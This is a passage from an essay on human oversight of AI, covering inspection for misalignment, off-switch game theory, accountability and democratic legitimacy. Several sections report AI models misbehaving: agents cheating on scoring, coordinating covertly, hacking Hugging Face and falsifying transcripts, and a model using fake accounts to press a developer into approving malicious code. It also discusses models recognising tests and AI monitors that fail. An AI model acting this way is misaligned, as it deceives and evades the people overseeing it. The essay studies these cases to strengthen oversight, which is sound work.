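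Inspectors already face this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

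Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

### The off-switch game

Tests can miss a misaligned goal, so it would help if AI systems let people correct them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system has a reason to allow correction. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the off switch.

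Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A human who always chooses correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *q*. She allows the good action with probability 1 − *q* and the bad one with probability *q*:

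value of deferring = 8(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 8 − 14*q*

Deferring beats acting at once if 8 − 14*q* is more than 2, so the human's error rate, *q*, must be below 3/7, or about 43 percent. This is the break-even rule for catching errors, with the sizes of the gains and losses included. The action is bad 20 percent of the time, but a human who is wrong 40 percent of the time is still worth consulting because a bad outcome loses three times what a good one gains.

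The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8 | 14% of the time |
| 99% | 9.6 | 3% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | never better |

A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and loses something whenever the human is wrong. If its certainty is misplaced, it will resist correction when people most need to correct it.

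Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a fallible human, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The robot's incentive to defer, meaning the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative, is then

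*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

Here *R* is how much the human's probability of allowing an action increases, on average, as its value to her rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

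*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when a robot learns a fallible human's preferences from what she communicates, it leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. But designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too unsure will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

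The game is a guide to building systems that accept oversight, but it assumes that the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the human. Software that aims to keep recorded complaints low has no such reason to defer to a manager, because the manager's objection is only an obstacle to that aim. The game can't show which kind of system a developer has built, so someone still has to find out.

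### The cost of obedience

Always obeying people can also lead to worse outcomes for them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and then does what seems best for her. The paper proves that if the second robot reasons perfectly from a correct model, it does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the human's orders are always the best ones. For example, a self-driving car should slow down when its owner takes over in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

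The advantage comes entirely from disobeying. As the robot learns the human's preferences, it eventually follows only her optimal orders. The worse her judgment, the more the robot eventually gains by ignoring her, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of her preferences.

The proof depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong model, choosing among ten actions. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out something the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

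The agency's software could make the same mistake. Suppose its model of good service covers accuracy and cost but not distress. A caseworker tells it to phone a frail claimant instead of sending the usual letter. The call costs more and makes the decision no more accurate, so the software treats a sensible order as an error. It would disobey because its model leaves out distress, and it would calculate that disobeying was an improvement.

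Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment, and checks how often it would have followed a human's first order if it had acted on its own model. With their learning method, a robot with a good model should nearly always follow that order. If it wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. This made robots with incomplete models do better without making the others do worse.

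Milli and colleagues eventually want robots that decide intelligently when to obey. Until then they recommend erring towards obedience, much as AI developers now describe human oversight as suited to the present period. Their result strengthens the case for inspection, because a system with a faulty model may sincerely but wrongly report that overruling people is good for them.

### An investigation at OpenAI

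In July 2026, agents made by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI didn't know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found.

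OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat to get a passing score. An effort to learn how the automated scoring worked led to the break-in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would help the group.

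More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly took part, so these were not independent mistakes. Someone who monitored only the scores might have missed the problem, because the agents were trying to make cheating look like success.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to study more data, and they spent six days at its offices in total. Wijk and colleagues report that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts on the first two visits but eventually received about 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board and questioned nine researchers.

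The investigators couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had closed that model to its own researchers too. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May. The investigation therefore gave a detailed account of one week's misconduct but little basis for judging whether the same models would do something worse elsewhere.

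### What inspectors need to see

Inspectors need transcripts of everything an agent did, because any missing transcript could contain bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a company can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, so METR's involvement helped before its staff had read those transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

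Inspectors also need the agents' reasoning records, because the same action can come from a misunderstanding or a bad aim. At OpenAI, the investigators concluded from these records that most agents wanted to understand the scoring and weren't mainly after the answers. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its action. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They checked the transcripts against the message board, a second source that inspectors elsewhere may not have.

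Training details matter because transcripts show what a system did but often not why it came to behave that way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers trace the worst ones back to the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases part of its case for low risk on the specific processes used to train the company's models. An outsider can't check that argument by questioning the finished model. In the OpenAI investigation, the company redacted some context about how it trained and used the main model.

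Inspectors must also see models that the developer uses only internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype not intended for release, so someone who tested only OpenAI's products would never have encountered it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot with a one-month assessment window.

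Finally, inspectors need the evidence that companies remove from public reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers had the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

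Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason to expect low risk as models improve. More accurate benefits software leaves fewer mistakes for a caseworker to catch, but a more capable misaligned system can do more damage.

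### Whom to appoint, and on whose terms

Detecting misalignment requires specialists, rather than experienced caseworkers, who can read agents' transcripts, understand how developers train models and design tests that a misaligned system might fail. These specialists don't need to approve individual decisions, so a small team could serve many users of the same model. The team needs authority to ask for more data, since the first set it receives may be incomplete.

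Reviewers should also be independent of the developer, because it can lose sales or have to delay a product if they find a problem. Their independence depends partly on who can stop them from publishing. In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

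Anthropic changed those terms in October 2026. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that the company can require narrow redactions and that its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

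OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Limits on scope can matter as much as redactions. In the August investigation, OpenAI limited the questions, so the findings did not cover the origins of the agents' behaviour.

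Greater access can produce findings that are harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data to examine how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing.

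The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Some critics think no arrangement of this kind can be independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that bar accountants from auditing people they are close to would disqualify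 many of METR's evaluators.

Anthropic gave up its veto after Gyges wrote in September, which answers part of the complaint. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation. The objection that companies can revoke access is harder to answer. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that investigators who displease a company may not be invited back, and proposed that the law should compel access after serious incidents, as it does for American transport accidents. Investigators could then press for evidence without risking their future access.

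### Whether inspectors could recognise it

Even an independent inspector with every record might not recognise misalignment in a system more capable than she is. She might not understand its plans, or might accept a plausible explanation for something harmful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. A good record so far doesn't rule out this worry, because experience with models that people can understand may not apply to models that are too capable for them to follow.

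In the off-switch example, an overseer who allows every harmful action and blocks 5 percent of the good ones is worse than none. Deferring to her has a value of 1.6, compared with 2 for acting at once. Better access to transcripts helps only if she can recognise harm in them.

Mitchell and colleagues note that agents already produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to read their transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have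 noticed if it had.

Inspectors could address some of these problems by using a model from another developer and comparing its summaries with the original records. They could also mix in transcripts of known misconduct to measure how much the AI reviewer catches, as the agency would plant faulty claims to test a caseworker. But people would be checking only a sample of another machine's work, and the reviewer might catch the planted misconduct and still miss kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

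Inspectors may also be able to notice that a system is misbehaving without matching its abilities. The agents at OpenAI coordinated hundreds of participants across several lines of research, but they discussed cheating in language that people could read. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving humans, so the case is encouraging for inspectors but a poor guide to how well they would catch a system that does try to deceive them. Catching misbehavior this way also depends on developers keeping reasoning records readable and giving inspectors the originals, since summaries written by another model could leave out the incriminating parts.

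A stronger reply is that inspectors can judge the developer's evidence even when they can't judge the system. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have to find a hidden aim in Anthropic's models to conclude that the company's methods might miss one. Under this approach, the developer must show that its tests would have revealed a dangerous aim. If it can't, an inspector can report that the evidence doesn't settle whether the system has one, and the company or a regulator can restrict what the system is allowed to do.

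Detecting misalignment requires some agreement on what good evidence looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety and wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that safety standards don't have to rest on opaque judgment. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw about the pace of AI research.

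## Oversight to assign accountability

Suppose the agency's caseworkers and inspectors all do their jobs well, and the software still wrongly refuses a claim. The claimant can't pay her rent and loses her flat. She will want compensation, an explanation and a sincere apology. The software has no money to pay her, a court can't punish it, and it can't apologise sincerely. Unless a person or an organisation answers for the decision, she bears the whole loss from a mistake she didn't make.

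Accountability can also prevent harm. A manager who knows she will have to defend the system has a reason to test it before launch and to shut it down when complaints pile up. To assign accountability, the agency needs an overseer who can fairly answer for what the system does, even if she never corrects a claim herself.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for it. He notes that we ordinarily hold someone responsible if he burns down his house with a normal candle, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. The difference is control, since people know what a candle normally does and can decide how to use it safely, but they can't plan for an explosion.

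A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The building's owner could say that nobody told it to skip that floor. Machines that learn by trial and error must make some errors, so an error doesn't prove that anyone built the machine badly. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines and will therefore face a growing number of harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

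Having a person verify each decision can remove the reason for using the machine. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to confirm every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The benefits agency has a milder version of this problem, because the software saves less time the longer a caseworker needs before she can take responsibility for a decision.

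The argument is much stronger for single outputs than for the decision to use the system. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, the head of the agency can't know which claims the software will get wrong, but she can learn from an audit to expect about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims. If she launches the software without a way to appeal its decisions, she is responsible for harm she could foresee. A gap remains only for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed. Societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

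### Tracking and tracing

Engineers and managers might also prevent the gap from opening. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of its wolf photos had snow in the background. It gave correct answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Michigan's fraud software had a similar flaw, because it relied on unanswered questionnaires even though fraud depends on intent.

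The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand what it can do, how it may affect people, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. An engineer who knows the software's weaknesses but doesn't consider himself responsible for its use and a director who accepts responsibility for software she doesn't understand don't meet this condition even together, because one person must have both kinds of understanding.

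Tracing allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a manager who approved a system can be responsible for a refusal it made, even if she never saw that refusal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that control doesn't require being close to the decision in time or space. Being close isn't enough either, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't really control it.

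A system can meet both conditions and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why he is plainly guilty. This is the right result for a theory of accountability, but it makes "meaningful human control" a poor guarantee of safety. The tracking condition also leaves open whether the minister's reasons or the claimants' should count, which is a question of legitimacy.

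### Explanation, blame and liability

When people demand that someone answer for a decision, they may want someone to explain it, take moral blame for it or be legally liable for it. The agency can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

| Demand | What the claimant gets | Who can meet it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The reasons for the refusal | Anyone with the records, sometimes with software's help | A record of the facts and rules behind the decision |
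| Moral blame | Censure of the person at fault | Only a person who had enough control | Knowledge, authority and time to act |
| Legal liability | Usually compensation | Whoever the law names, including a company | A rule that says who pays |

If a software tool shows that the claimant was refused because her wage was misread, she has an explanation but nobody to blame. If the law makes the agency pay for every wrongful refusal, she can get her money even if no one was careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

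The gap Matthias describes mainly concerns blame and fault-based liability. A government could therefore give claimants explanations and compensation without first deciding whether anyone deserves blame. It would be a mistake to appoint a scapegoat in order to provide either.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations sometimes use people this way, whether or not they intend to. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent.

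Elish describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

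The 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S McCain and a tanker shows how investigators can look for causes beyond the operator's actions. According to GlobalSpec, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering while moving the engine controls from one station to another. The crew believed they had lost steering, and the ships collided about three minutes later. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

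Responsibility for the accident extends beyond the sailor at the touchscreen, the obvious person to blame. PassageMaker lists the official findings: the design of the screen made such errors more likely, the written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control, and the training hadn't ensured that the crew could do it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship. The crew shared some of the blame, since they lost track of the situation and failed to follow the emergency procedure, which included warning nearby ships.

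Neither accident involved AI, but a caseworker could easily end up in the sailor's position. Suppose she has two minutes for each claim, can't see the payslip and needs a manager's approval to overrule the software. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, her signature is on it, and disciplining her would be much cheaper for the agency than replacing the software.

The natural reply is that the caseworker's blame should depend on whether she could have changed the decision, had the facts that showed it was wrong, and had enough time to act on them. She deserves some blame if she ignored a payslip that she had half an hour to read. If nobody gave her the payslip, an investigator should ask who designed her job.

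This reply works well after a single obvious failure, but people higher up can make excuses too. The manager can say he relied on the vendor's tests, and the vendor can say it relied on the agency's data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar chain in aviation. A pilot should check in advance that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and they may be responsible if they did their part badly. With enough people in the chain, each may have only a small share of the blame. The agency can avoid this by deciding before launch who must check what, and by giving those people the means to do it.

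### How mock jurors assign blame

Ordinary people consider more than power, information and time when they assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions. One version involved no AI. In the other four, an AI had either missed the problem too or caught it, and the jurors either did or didn't learn how often the AI was wrong.

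Jurors were harsher when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. In that version, 72.9 percent found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake, according to Penn State's summary of the experiment. They therefore judged a radiologist who agreed with a faulty AI less harshly than one who overruled a correct AI, although the patient suffered the same harm in both cases.

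Jurors were less severe towards radiologists who had overruled an AI when they were told its error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is reasonable. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that an AI flags nine of those along with 50 normal scans. About 85 percent of its alarms are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. A juror who hears only that the AI caught this bleed is likely to overestimate how reliable its warning was.

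A second experiment, published in 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that researchers randomly divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. Both groups heard about a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly called the scan normal. One group heard that the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, and the other that the radiologist had read it both before and after. Nearly 75 percent of the first group found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent of the second. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

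Jurors weren't necessarily wrong to give credit for a second reading, because it may be a sign of care. But it didn't help this patient, and the radiologist had the same chance to heed the AI's warning in both versions. Hospitals might therefore adopt double reading because it looks diligent, whether or not it catches more bleeds. The result gives the agency another reason to have caseworkers record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, since the record would show they had judged the case independently.

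Both experiments used short hypothetical cases, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Both dealt with missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful treatment. They do suggest that a reviewer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI even when she doubts it, which may make her decisions less accurate.

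### Whom to name, and what they must know

For each system, the agency should make one senior person accountable, such as its head of claims. If three managers share the role, each may assume that another has done the checking. The person named needs the authority to delay the system's launch, change its settings, suspend it and reverse its past decisions. She also needs enough time to oversee it. A manager who works 1,600 hours a year and answers for 30 systems can spend only about an hour a week on each, even if she does nothing else.

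The person accountable for an AI system may be far from the individual case. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) summarises case studies from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. At one large bank, an AI system monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new rules for detecting fraud, which people review before the bank uses them. Nobody could answer for 80 million separate judgments, but a person who approves a rule can explain why she did. The system now accounts for 75 percent of the bank's card fraud rules and has helped to cut its fraud losses by more than a fifth.

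The named person needs enough information before approving a system to justify believing that it is fit for use. A vendor's statement that the system is 99 percent accurate isn't enough, because the vendor may have tested it on very different claimants. She should see how it performs on a sample of the agency's own claims, how its errors differ between groups, and which failures the developer already knows about, but she doesn't need to understand every internal calculation.

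Even this may be more than a busy official can manage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. They doubt that commanders can assess all of this in practice, even if official procedures require it. The agency's head of claims would likewise need training and her own technical staff.

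Other people must be able to reconstruct a decision after it is made. The agency should record what information the system had, which version and settings it used, what it recommended, what the caseworker saw and who approved the arrangement. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. Michigan's claimants, for example, were still waiting for a judge to approve their settlement in 2024, more than six years after the state finished reviewing the fraud findings. Some banks in the FSB's case studies keep a central inventory of each AI system's purpose, risk rating and responsible staff, so an investigator can find out who was in charge.

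Even if better software cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, the agency would still make 100 wrong decisions a year, and each affected claimant would need a named person to answer for the mistake.

### Liability without a case reviewer

None of these duties requires a person to approve every claim, and several legal arrangements work without that approval. Under strict liability, for example, the agency would have to compensate a claimant for a wrongful refusal even if nobody had been careless. The claimant would have to prove the harm and its cause, but would not have to identify the person at fault.

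Strict liability can also encourage care. Suppose that 1,000 wrong refusals a year cost claimants €600 each, or €600,000 in total, and that a €100,000 audit programme would prevent a third of them. An agency that pays for all the harm saves €200,000 in compensation by running the audits. If it pays only when a claimant can prove carelessness, and one in ten can, the audits save it €20,000, which is less than they cost, so it has no financial reason to run them. The incentive is weaker in practice, because many people never learn that a decision was wrong and a public agency pays with taxpayers' money. Compensation also involves no blame, so it does little for a claimant who wants somebody to admit fault.

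Insurance ensures there is money to pay claimants, but it can remove the agency's financial incentive to prevent mistakes if the premium stays the same however many it makes. An insurer can restore that incentive by charging more for a worse record or by requiring audits, which makes the insurer a kind of overseer too. Software is hard to insure because one fault can produce thousands of wrong decisions at once, as it did in Michigan.

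The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove the defect and its link to the harm, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool but not a claimant who lost only her benefits.

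Financial regulation offers a model for making executives responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named person remains legally accountable for outcomes in their area however the firm produces them, as Loftus explains in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*. Regulators can penalise an executive for a breach in her area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, so an AI error alone doesn't make her guilty. This is close to the principle that blame should fall on those with the power, information and time to act.

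Financial officials have increasingly favoured this approach over reviewing single outputs. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be necessary. Firms had made similar points at Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, where several proposed more testing and monitoring and firmer limits on what systems may do (Bank of England, 2026). Firms have an interest in avoiding the cost of reviewers, but the speed of AI agents is still a real obstacle to human review.

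The officials still support some case review. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 voluntary practices for the boards and senior managers of financial firms. Freas and colleagues summarise them as saying that firms should give people clear responsibility for AI and set points at which a person must review material decisions and can override them. A bank might let an agent make small payments by itself but require a person to approve a large business loan.

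Executives can become moral crumple zones too. PA Consulting warns that they may remain formally accountable for thousands of automated decisions while seeing too little of what happens and receiving overly positive reports. The risk is greater when a firm buys its AI from a vendor. Banks in the FSB's case studies were legally accountable for the results of vendors' tools but often couldn't see the training data or the details of the model. A benefits agency that buys its AI should secure access to test results and incident records in its contract, because its head of claims can't fairly answer for a system the vendor won't let her examine.

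## Oversight for democratic legitimacy

Suppose a software company took over the agency's work, decided claims accurately, named an executive to answer for every mistake and paid full compensation. Claimants could still question its legitimacy by asking who gave it the right to decide which of them receives public money.

Four arguments connect legitimacy with human oversight. The first is that public power should come from the people, through officials they can remove. The second is that the state owes people reasons and a hearing when it makes decisions about them. The third is that being judged by a machine may offend a person's dignity. The fourth is that officials who can refuse an order protect the public against rulers who abuse their power. These arguments often appear together, but only the dignity argument clearly requires a person to decide individual cases.

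### Officials whom voters can remove

Under Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken chain between the voters and every official who exercises that authority. Voters elect a parliament, parliament elects a chancellor, the chancellor chooses ministers, and ministers appoint and instruct officials. The chain is partly personal, because each office-holder owes the job to someone higher up. It also covers the content of officials' decisions, because officials must follow the statutes that parliament passes.

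Nobody appoints software to public office, even though it can follow a statute at least as faithfully as a tired caseworker. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. A fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight could qualify, but a decision to forgive a debt because repayment would be unfair could not.

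Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code sets a looser rule for benefits. A benefits office may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. It must also consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated process would miss, so it couldn't ignore her note that the payslip in her file belongs to her father.

The discretion test is harder to apply to software that learns from data, because somebody may have exercised discretion while building it. Suppose the agency can set its fraud detector at either of two thresholds:

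| Threshold | Innocent people accused | Fraudsters missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Low | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The high threshold produces fewer mistakes. But someone who thinks missing a fraudster is twice as bad as accusing an innocent person would prefer the low one, which on that view does 800 units of harm, compared with 900 for the high one. Testing can't show which view is right. If an engineer at the software company picks the threshold, she makes a public policy choice for which voters can't punish her at an election.

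By this argument, a minister, or an official the minister can dismiss, should choose the threshold and defend it in public. The argument doesn't require a person to approve each claim, since voters have no more say over one caseworker's decision than over the software's. One weakness is that hardly anyone votes based on a fraud threshold. But a threshold is easier to challenge when a minister has to defend it in parliament than when it is a default setting that nobody remembers choosing.

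### Reasons and a hearing

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. She wanted to know how the credit company had reached that result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the computation is enough.

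A true explanation can still be useless to the person who gets it. If the agency tells a claimant that income was the main factor in its refusal, she can't know whether the software misread her wage. If it says that it recorded her income as €2,400 a month and that the limit is €1,500, she can dispute the figure or the rule.

The claimant also needs someone to dispute the decision with. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Michigan's reviewers also reversed some fraud findings after reaching the claimant. Both examples support human review on grounds of accuracy, but a hearing may also matter, even if it doesn't change the result, because it treats the claimant as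 someone whose account counts.

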